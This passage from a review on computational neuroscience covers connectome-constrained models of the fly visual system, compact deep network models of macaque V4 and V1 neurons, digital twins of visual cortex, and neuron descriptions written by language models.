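In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) gave every unit and every connection in their model a counterpart in the fly. They started from a connectome, a map of all the synapses in a piece of brain, which researchers reconstruct from electron microscope images. The model covers 64 cell types in the parts of the optic lobe that detect motion, with 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections.

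In this system, convolution is close to a literal description of the anatomy. The fly's eye is a grid of nearly identical facets with a column of cells behind each one, and the wiring repeats from column to column. Lappalainen and colleagues therefore assumed that two cells of given types at a given distance have the same connection everywhere. The voltage *V* of neuron *i* follows

$$\tau_i\frac{dV_i}{dt}=-V_i+V_i^{\text{rest}}+\sum_j \sigma_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,N_{ij}\max(0,V_j)+e_i$$

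The number of synapses *N* comes from the connectome, and the sign *σ* comes from data on which transmitters and receptors the cells use. The input *e* is light, which only photoreceptors receive. Training sets only the time constant *τ* and resting voltage *V*ʳᵉˢᵗ for each cell type, and the strength *α* of a single synapse for each of 604 kinds of connection between types. This makes 734 parameters, counting the type CT1 twice because the model treats its parts in two regions separately. Without the connectome, the researchers would have had to estimate well over a million.

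They trained the model, without neural recordings, to estimate how each part of the picture moves in clips from an animated film. A small extra network converted the modelled cells' activity into motion estimates. It received only the activity at the current moment, so the modelled circuit had to make the comparison between past and present that motion detection requires. They trained 50 versions from different starting values and concentrated on the ten that performed best.

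Lappalainen and colleagues compared the results with 26 published studies. For all 32 cell types whose preference was known, the median prediction across the models was correct about whether the cell responds more strongly to brightening or to dimming. The best model got 30 right. The models also correctly identified T4 and T5 as the fly's motion detectors, with T4 responding to moving bright edges and T5 to moving dark ones, and found no direction preference in the cells that provide their input. The best models were clearly wrong about Tm4, predicting the opposite response to light from that of the real cell.

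The 32 correct preferences depend more on the wiring than on the training. When the researchers kept the connectome but gave the 734 parameters random values, the models still predicted bright or dark preference accurately, but predicted direction preference poorly. When they kept only which types connect, without the details for individual cells, the trained models predicted activity poorly. Merging all excitatory types into one, and all inhibitory types into another, hurt predictions about as much as using random parameters. So the predictions depend on the finer division into types, not only on whether a cell excites or inhibits.

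Every unit in this model represents a cell, so researchers can silence a cell type, cut one kind of connection or trace the current into one neuron. They can't do any of this with a weighted sum of image-recognition units. In the model, T4 cells detect the direction of motion mainly because the timing of inhibition from a cell type called Mi4 depends on that direction, as experiments had suggested. Excitation between neighbouring T4 cells also plays a role in the model, which research on this circuit had largely overlooked.

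### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Combining a connectome with a task narrows the possible mechanisms but may leave more than one. T4c, one of four T4 subtypes, prefers upward motion in real flies. Among the 50 models there were three groups, in which T4c preferred upward motion, preferred downward motion, or had no preference. Their average errors on the motion task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, so the error of the group with the correct preference was less than half a per cent lower than that of the group with the opposite preference.

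Measuring the preference of a single cell type, T4c, separates these groups far better than task performance does. The upward and downward models differed in whether two input types, Mi4 and Mi9, preferred light or dark. Among models with the correct T4c preference, the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9 are also correct. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* cites theoretical work that similarly concludes that one wiring diagram often allows many patterns of activity, and that recordings from a few neurons can be enough to choose among them.

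To test when wiring is most informative, Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits and modelled them as if they were brains. When 10 per cent of the possible connections were present, the activity of models given only the wiring and the task matched that of the original units at a median correlation of 0.85. With 80 per cent present, the median correlation was 0.38. When the wiring data also included rough connection strengths, it was above 0.9 whatever the share of connections present. Real circuits are sparse, and synapse counts give some information about connection strength, so the fly model had both advantages.

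*FlyHack* (2026) tests how much conclusions from this model depend on the choice of intervention, circuit representation, trained version and comparison model. It cautions that comparisons with other kinds of network don't isolate the effect of the wiring, because those networks also differ in other ways, such as feedback, time constants and training. The model also leaves out electrical synapses and chemicals that alter how neurons respond, and it performs only one of the many tasks of the fly's visual system. The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) adds that a static wiring diagram doesn't specify how cells adapt, which may keep such models from predicting responses to new kinds of stimuli.

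Wiring can also suggest what cells do without training a network. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) worked out receptive fields for six cell types in the fly's optic lobe from their connections. He predicted that these cells signal the orientation of a stimulus, much like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and recordings can now test this prediction.

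### What primate cortex lacks

The fly models depended on a short list of known cell types, either a genetic switch for each type or a complete wiring diagram, and a repeating layout that let one set of connections stand for hundreds. Researchers could also check them against decades of physiology. The salamander model was built without a wiring diagram or genetic tools, but it needed only three layers, and experimenters could put electrodes into the interneurons.

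Researchers have little of this for the ventral stream. Jain and Lichtman (2026) point out that many neurons have thousands of partners, often far away, and that the human brain has trillions of synapses. In the fly, motion detection happens in a small circuit close to the eye, whereas recognising an object involves several large cortical areas with feedback between them. A connectome of a single patch of V4 would miss most of the cells that send it input. Experimenters also have no set of genetic lines for monkeys like the one they have for flies. Even if they did, knockout training needs many animals for each silenced type, and most of the monkey studies of IT and V4 described so far used two animals. The excitatory neurons of the cortex also may not come in distinct types that experimenters could silence separately.

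Mouse cortex is the most likely next step because researchers have good genetic tools for it and a large wiring diagram of part of it. The MICrONS project has combined the positions, connections and recorded activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in mouse visual cortex. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks*, researchers have used these data to set the starting weights and layout of recurrent networks, which then did better on decision-making tasks than networks without such constraints. The tie to known cells is much weaker here than in the fly. Training can move the weights away from the measured wiring, and better task performance doesn't show that any unit responds like the neuron it represents. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* also cites 2025 work on mouse visual cortex in which researchers used wiring data to assign parts of a model to cell types.

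Nobody has yet made a model of monkey V4 or IT with a unit for each cell type. Some researchers have tried other ways to make models of these areas easier to understand, such as building the small V4 networks described in Neuroscience News' *Mini-AI Decodes the Macaque Visual Brain*.

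## Can models of the cortex be made small or plain enough to explain?

The networks that best predict responses in V4 have tens of millions of parameters, and their units don't correspond to particular cells. But a model can be easier to understand without having a unit for every cell type. Researchers have built networks for single neurons in monkey cortex that are small enough to inspect filter by filter. They have also tried replacing the network with a few sentences about what drives or suppresses a neuron.

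### Recording from V4 in a closed loop

Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, investigated how small a good model of a V4 neuron can be. They first built a model with 60 million parameters, then compressed it into models with about 12,000 parameters, 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy. The accuracy figures below come from their 2023 preprint, *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, which describes the experiments in detail.

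The recordings came from arrays of 96 electrodes in V4 of three macaques. In each trial, the monkey looked at a dot while six or eight images appeared for a tenth of a second each. The training data included about 78,000 different images, and a typical session covered about 50 neurons and 2,000 images.

In some of the sessions, the researchers worked in a closed loop, choosing part of the images using the results of earlier sessions. Their model was an ensemble of 25 small networks, each of which predicted the same neurons' responses from a middle layer of ResNet-50. Before a new session, they ran 500,000 photographs through the ensemble and picked those on which the networks disagreed most, since recording the neurons' responses could show which predictions were right. They also used "gaudy" images, made by setting each colour channel at each pixel to its maximum if it was above the image's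 average and to zero if it wasn't. This leaves eight colours and hard edges. Training on these two kinds of image gave better predictions for ordinary photographs than training on the same number of randomly chosen photographs.

The large model averaged the predictions of its 25 networks. A network fitted to a limited number of images also learns accidental patterns in them, and averaging reduces the resulting errors because each network learns different patterns.

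The scores below are the median noise-corrected explained variance for 219 neurons from sessions that the researchers had kept out of the training.

| Model | Median score |
|---|---|
| Small network trained directly on the recordings | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50, weighted sum of one layer's units | 0.45 |
| Compact models, one per neuron | 0.55 |
| Large model | 0.60 |

The large model explained a third more than ResNet-50. *AI, monkey brains, and the virtue of small thinking*, a Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory news release about the published study, reports a similar advantage of "more than 30%" over competing models. The scores may look low next to other V4 results partly because of the noise correction. Cowley and colleagues used Pospisil and Bair's method. On the same recordings, the Brain-Score benchmark's method gave scores about 0.15 higher and put some neurons above 1, which is impossible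 for a true share.

On V4 recordings from another laboratory, the large model scored 0.62 and ResNet-50 scored 0.60. So the large model still worked on neurons it had not been trained on, but it lost almost all of its advantage.

### From 60 million parameters to about 12,000

The small network that the researchers trained directly on the recordings did badly because it fitted the noise in the neurons' responses to the few images available. They solved this with knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. The large model predicted each neuron's responses to 12 million photographs, and a network with five layers of 100 filters learned from those predictions, which, unlike the recordings, don't vary when the same image is shown again.

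Cowley and colleagues then pruned the small network. They ranked the filters in each layer by how much their output varied across 5,000 photographs and removed as many of the least variable as they could while the rest still accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the layer's output. They then retrained the network. The resulting compact models, one for each neuron, had a median of 164 filters, compared with about 150,000 in the large model.

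Compression lowered the median score by 0.05. The scores of the compact and large models correlated at 0.96 across neurons, so the drop was not much larger for any one kind of neuron. The published study found that models of V1 and IT can also be compressed strongly. *Compression-enabled interpretability of voxelwise encoding models* reports that, in human brain scans, some compressed networks predicted responses in parts of the early visual areas better than the uncompressed network.

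A compact model is small enough to email, and one diagram can show all of its spatial filters. Michigan Public's *Scientists make a pocket-sized AI brain with help from monkey neurons* (2026) puts its size at about 10,000 variables. But from the second layer on, the models filter space and channels separately, and the diagram leaves out the weights that mix the channels, so you have to look those up to follow a computation.

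### Showing monkeys the images that the models picked

A compact model could predict a neuron's responses to ordinary photographs well and still be wrong about what the neuron prefers. To check this, Cowley and colleagues used the models to choose or make images, then showed the images to two of the monkeys in later sessions while recording from 78 neurons.

| Images | Change in the neurons' average response |
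|---|---|
| Best of 500,000 photographs, according to the model | +137% compared with random photographs |
| Images synthesized by activation maximization | +153% compared with random photographs |
| Photographs altered slightly to raise the response | +84% compared with the originals |
| Photographs altered slightly to lower the response | −33% compared with the originals |
| Best photographs, with the patches that matter most blurred | −46% compared with the originals |
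| Best photographs, with random patches blurred | −4% compared with the originals |

The slight alterations are the most impressive result. They changed pixel values by at most about 4 per cent of the full range on average. Among the countless ways to make such a small change, the models found ones that shifted the responses of real neurons in the intended direction.

The models were much worse at predicting how strongly a neuron would respond to synthesized images. They predicted that neurons would fire an average of 112 more spikes per second for these images than for the best photographs, but the neurons responded about equally to both. For the synthesized images, the models' squared errors were 27 times as large as those from always guessing the neurons' average response. So activation maximization found images that the neurons respond to, but it also pushed the models into a range where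 their predictions meant little.

The electrodes can drift, so the researchers couldn't be sure they were recording the same neurons in each session. They paired each neuron with the compact model that best predicted its responses to the other images in the new session, and then looked at the neuron's responses to the test images made with that model. The pairing and the test used different images, so the test wasn't circular. But the model paired with a neuron may have been built for a different neuron with similar preferences.

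### Shared filters early, few filters late

The compact models typically kept about 50 filters in each of their first three layers but only five to ten in each later layer. Cowley and colleagues call this sharp drop the consolidation step. Pruning from the first layer to the last, instead of the reverse, left a median of 264 filters, but the drop remained.

The early layers were also more alike from model to model than the later ones. The researchers therefore trained one network to predict all 219 neurons, with the same filters for every neuron in the first three layers. With only 10 filters in each of these layers, it did better than ResNet-50, and going beyond about 50 barely improved the score. Yet the neurons were very different, as the outputs of two compact models shared only 11 per cent of their variance on average.

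From this, Cowley and colleagues infer that V4 neurons don't each need their own circuit in V1 and V2. Many V4 neurons could draw on the same early cells and combine their signals differently. That is plausible, but the similarity of the early layers is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because networks trained on photographs tend to have similar early filters anyway, and all the compact models learned by imitating the same large model. The network with shared filters is better evidence because it shows that a small common set is enough for good predictions, though not that the cortex uses one.

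### How one model detects dots

To see whether a compact model can be explained, the researchers took apart one that responds to small dots. They tested it with drawn dots of different sizes, positions and numbers. It responded most strongly when the dots had a radius of about five pixels and when there were about three of them on the right side of the image.

You might expect such a model to contain filters shaped like dots, with a bright centre and a dark surround. Cowley and colleagues found none in the first three layers. To locate the preference for size, they removed filters and measured the effect on the model's responses to dots of different sizes:

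$$D=\frac{\sum_x\big(\tilde r_{\text{cut}}(x)-\tilde r(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \tilde r(x)^2}$$

Here $\tilde r(x)$ is the intact model's response to a dot of size *x*, minus its average response over all sizes, and $\tilde r_{\text{cut}}$ is the same quantity for the model with a filter removed. Suppose the intact model responds with 10, 40 and 10 to a tiny, a small and a large dot. If removing a filter changes these responses to 15, 15 and 15, the size preference is gone and *D* is 1. If it changes them to 5, 35 and 5, the preference is intact and *D* is 0, because subtracting the average removes the overall drop.

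Removing a single filter in the first three layers had little effect, but removing one particular filter in the fourth layer raised *D* to about 1. Since no single third-layer filter was essential, the researchers removed them one after another, least important first, as in the fly model. They could remove more than 40 of the 54 before the preference for size began to disappear. Among the last 12, they found six that carry out a simple computation. The other six seemed redundant or had weaker effects.

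Four of the six filters each respond to a different corner of the dot, such as its upper left edge, and their weights shift these responses towards the dot's centre. The other two respond negatively to long edges. The network adds the six outputs at each position and rectifies the sum. With made-up numbers, it works like this:

| Dot | Each corner response | Where the four corner responses land | Inhibition | Output |
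|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.2 | On one spot | 0 | 0.8 |
| Small | 1 | On one spot | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| Large | 1 | On four separate spots | 1.2 | 0 |

A tiny dot gives too little excitation. A small dot's four corner responses overlap at one spot, and it has no long edges to cause much inhibition. A large dot's corners are too far apart for their responses to overlap, and its long edges cancel each corner's contribution. Overlap and inhibition both matter in this example. If the large dot's four corner responses had landed on one spot, the output would have been 4 − 1.2 = 2.8.

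The preference for about three dots arises later in the network, where the last layers pick out the border of the region the dots cover. One dot covers too small a region, and many dots push the border outside the area the model responds to.

### From the dot model to a circuit in V4

Unlike pictures of preferred images, this explanation shows how the model computes its response, and the removals show which parts the computation uses. It also suggests that real dot-selective V4 neurons may get excitation from cells that prefer curved corners and inhibition that long edges trigger. If so, silencing the source of the inhibition should make a dot neuron respond to larger dots as well. Cowley and colleagues suggest testing the hypothesis by tracing connections and disturbing parts of the circuit. Matt Smith, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Pecchia's *Small models, big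 insights into vision* (2026) that small models help researchers develop hypotheses for the laboratory. The team is extending the models to video.

The tests in monkeys so far show that V4 has dot-selective neurons. The researchers chose five compact models that looked like dot detectors and recorded from the five neurons that matched them best. All five neurons had a preferred position, size and number of dots, which differed from neuron to neuron. For one neuron, the synthesized images did not produce stronger responses than ordinary photographs. The model the researchers took apart was not among the five, because its neuron was in a different monkey.

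None of these experiments tested the mechanism. A V4 neuron could prefer small dots because it adds up four corner signals, or because it gets input from V1 or V2 cells that already prefer spots. Either way, it would respond to the same drawn dots. The six filters also don't correspond to identified cells, and the model doesn't specify which inhibitory cells would correspond to the two inhibitory filters. Even so, the hypothesis is far more specific than anything you could get from a weighted sum of 500 units. An experimenter knows what kinds of cell to look for among the neuron's inputs, and might find that they aren't there.

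### Two layers are enough for V1

In V1, where the Gabor description partly accounts for neurons' responses, the models can be even simpler. Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, recorded from more than 29,000 neurons in mouse V1 while the mice saw up to 65,000 natural images. Networks with two convolutional layers predicted responses about as well as deeper ones in both mouse and monkey V1. Cadena and colleagues had needed three layers when they trained networks on macaque V1.

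The first layer could be very small, with 16 filters, but the second needed 320 when one network predicted all the neurons. Fitting the network to more neurons at once didn't improve its predictions, so Du and colleagues fitted a separate "minimodel" to each neuron. The minimodels needed an average of 32 second-layer filters for a mouse neuron and only 7 for a monkey neuron, and they matched the best larger models, explaining about 70 per cent of the variance.

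So a small set of early filters followed by a neuron-specific selection works in both V1 and V4. The population needs many filters because its neurons differ from one another, so the total of 320 doesn't measure how complicated any one neuron is.

Du and colleagues used the minimodels to study how a neuron comes to respond to a texture wherever its details fall. They measured how much of the variation in a neuron's responses depends on the category of texture and how much on the particular picture. For example, if a neuron's responses are 4 and 4 to two pictures of gravel, and 1 and 1 to two pictures of bark, all the variation depends on the category. If its responses are 4 and 1 for both materials, all the variation depends on the picture.

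Most of this invariance appeared at the model's final step, which adds up the second layer's outputs over an area of the image, rather than building up gradually from layer to layer. A neuron's invariance depended on the size of that area and on how similar its input channels were. Summing over a larger area makes the response depend less on exactly where each pebble lies. This is a simple explanation of one invariance, and it fits Hubel and Wiesel's scheme for complex cells. But it explains the minimodels, and the study doesn't identify cells that do this summing.

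### Neurons with a least favourite image

Most of the methods in the previous sections look for what drives a unit or neuron. For a rectified unit that is mostly silent, there isn't much else to find. But many cortical neurons fire steadily even when the animal sees a grey screen, so an image can lower their activity as well as raise it.

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) studied this with digital twins, which are networks trained on recorded neurons and used in their place for simulated experiments. The recordings covered 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, from two macaques per area, with 7,500 to 15,000 images per session. The V1 twins used the first layer of a ConvNeXt network, adjusted to fit the recordings, and the V4 twins used a fixed middle layer of ResNet-50. Each neuron had its own readout on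 top.

Karantzas and colleagues then used the twins to predict responses to 1.2 million photographs, far more than any monkey could look at. For each neuron, they ranked the photographs by predicted response and examined those at the top and bottom. They also optimized images to lower a neuron's response, the reverse of activation maximization.

Many neurons in both areas had two preferences, one feature that raised their activity and another that lowered it. Their activity changed roughly linearly as images shifted from one feature to the other. Other neurons were nearly silent for most images and responded strongly to a few, like classical feature detectors. The population ranged continuously between these two types. Neurons with two preferences also appeared in the visual cortex of mice.

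A description that covers only the most exciting images therefore misses half of what many neurons signal. Karantzas and colleagues note that their result is consistent with anatomical studies in mice and flies, in which particular inhibitory cells target particular excitatory ones. The twins can't confirm that such wiring explains the result, because they have no inhibitory cells and a response may fall either because inhibition rises or because excitation drops.

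The twins also don't cover all the neurons. The researchers kept a neuron only if its average responses correlated with the twin's predictions at more than 0.4, which corresponds to 16 per cent of the variance. Nearly all V1 neurons passed this lenient test, but only 52 per cent of V4 neurons did.

### Descriptions in words, tested on a digital twin

*Letting the neural code speak* uses these twins to describe neurons in ordinary language. For each of 438 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons, the researchers took the 15 photographs with the highest predicted responses and, for neurons with enough baseline activity, the 15 with the lowest. The language model Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a long caption for every photograph, then used the captions to summarise what the photographs in each group had in common. Working from captions helped because such models are poor at comparing many pictures at once.

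The program described one V4 neuron as preferring a prominent, high-contrast feature like an eye. For V1 neurons, it described oriented edges, the fineness of stripes, and whether the neuron preferred light or dark. Nobody had told the program that V1 neurons have these preferences, so this is a useful check on the method. Its descriptions of V4 neurons, which combined curvature, texture and colour, also match what physiologists had already found.

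To test a description, the researchers had a language model turn it into several prompts, which an image generator used to make new pictures. A program then shifted, rotated and resized each picture to get the strongest or weakest response, and did the same with random photographs for comparison. The table shows the share of neurons for which the best picture reached the most extreme 5 per cent of responses to natural images.

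| Area and aim | Pictures made from the description | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| V4, raise the response | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, raise the response | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, lower the response | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, lower the response | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The digital twins predicted all these responses. No monkey saw the pictures, and the researchers call a test in animals an essential next step.

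The weak result for suppression in V1 could have several causes. A V1 neuron may be suppressed in many unrelated ways that no single description can cover. Words may also be too imprecise to specify an exact tilt or stripe width, or the image generator may draw them inaccurately. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. It suggests that words describe V4 better than V1, where a Gabor function specifies the orientation and spatial frequency exactly.

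The test behind the 96 per cent figure used the top 5 per cent of 1.2 million photographs, or 60,000, whereas the description came from the top 15. A picture can therefore pass and still drive the neuron much less than the images that drive it most. With a stricter threshold, the top 1 per cent, the share for V4 was 84.4 per cent. Only about half of the recorded V4 neurons had a good enough twin, so the successful descriptions cover about half of the 394 neurons recorded.

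As with descriptions of network units, this kind of test can't reveal that a description is too narrow. The researchers saw a small example with the eye-like neuron. The photographs it responded to most strongly had backgrounds of many colours, but the generated pictures didn't show this tolerance of background colour.

The tools may also share biases. The photographs came from ImageNet, the V4 twin is built on a network also trained on it, and the language model and image generator probably learned from similar pictures. Something that all of them handle well could be mistaken for a property of the neuron. Shared biases alone can't explain the result, because the random photographs passed through the same twin and did far worse. The researchers say the result should still be checked on other kinds of image, such as scientific or artistic pictures.

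In a separate check, they asked whether neurons with similar responses also have similar descriptions. They computed the similarity of every pair of neurons, once from the neurons' activity and once from a numerical summary of the descriptions, and correlated the two lists. The correlation was 0.36 for V4 and 0.23 for V1. With the photographs in place of the descriptions, it was 0.52 for V4 and 0.62 for V1. The descriptions therefore preserve some of the relations between neurons but lose a good deal, especially in V1.

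### How far a digital twin can replace the cortex

Digital twins let researchers run experiments that would take too long in an animal. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Characterization of the Topography of V4 Neural Codes*, gave one twin of V4 the stimuli from several earlier studies, along with about 30,000 pictures of solid objects. Sites that preferred flat outlines also tended to prefer solid-looking objects, and sites that preferred textures tended to prefer flat surfaces. The earlier studies had tested these preferences in separate groups of neurons, so nobody could compare them. But this twin predicts the responses of blocks of cortex 90 micrometres wide, each containing many cells, so the result is evidence about the map of V4 and reveals little about single neurons.

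Accurate output also doesn't mean that a twin works like the cortex internally. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) examined a leading model of mouse visual cortex, which other researchers had trained on recordings from several mice watching natural videos. The model passes each video through ten convolutional layers, a recurrent stage, and a readout fitted to each mouse. Bertram and colleagues showed it moving gratings and dot patterns, recorded from its units as a physiologist would, and compared the responses with recordings from mouse retina and V1.

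Some units in the convolutional layers were strongly active whatever the pattern or its direction, and the researchers found no such group in the mouse. The recurrent stage was the most like V1, with units that preferred particular directions or orientations. In the readout, the units of each channel responded in nearly the same way, while real neurons of one functional type vary more. The final output resembled V1 in its overall organisation but had many brief responses that V1 neurons lack. Bertram and colleagues call the model only a "partial digital twin", and suggest adding recurrence to its early stages and limiting the features in its readout.

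Karantzas and colleagues and *Letting the neural code speak* use only the twin's outputs, so its hidden units need not resemble cells as long as its predictions are right. But both studies look at extreme responses, where the predictions may be wrong. The compact V4 models greatly overestimated responses to synthesized images, although these images drove the real neurons well. The pictures made from descriptions may therefore work in monkeys too, but the predicted response strengths are less trustworthy.

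The explanation of the dot detector depends on what happens inside the model, but the monkey experiments tested only the compact models' outputs. A further test could follow the retina study, in which Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their model's hidden units with interneurons that were not used in training. For V4, researchers would look in V1 and V2 for cells that respond like the compact models' early filters, then check whether those cells connect to the modeled V4 neurons.
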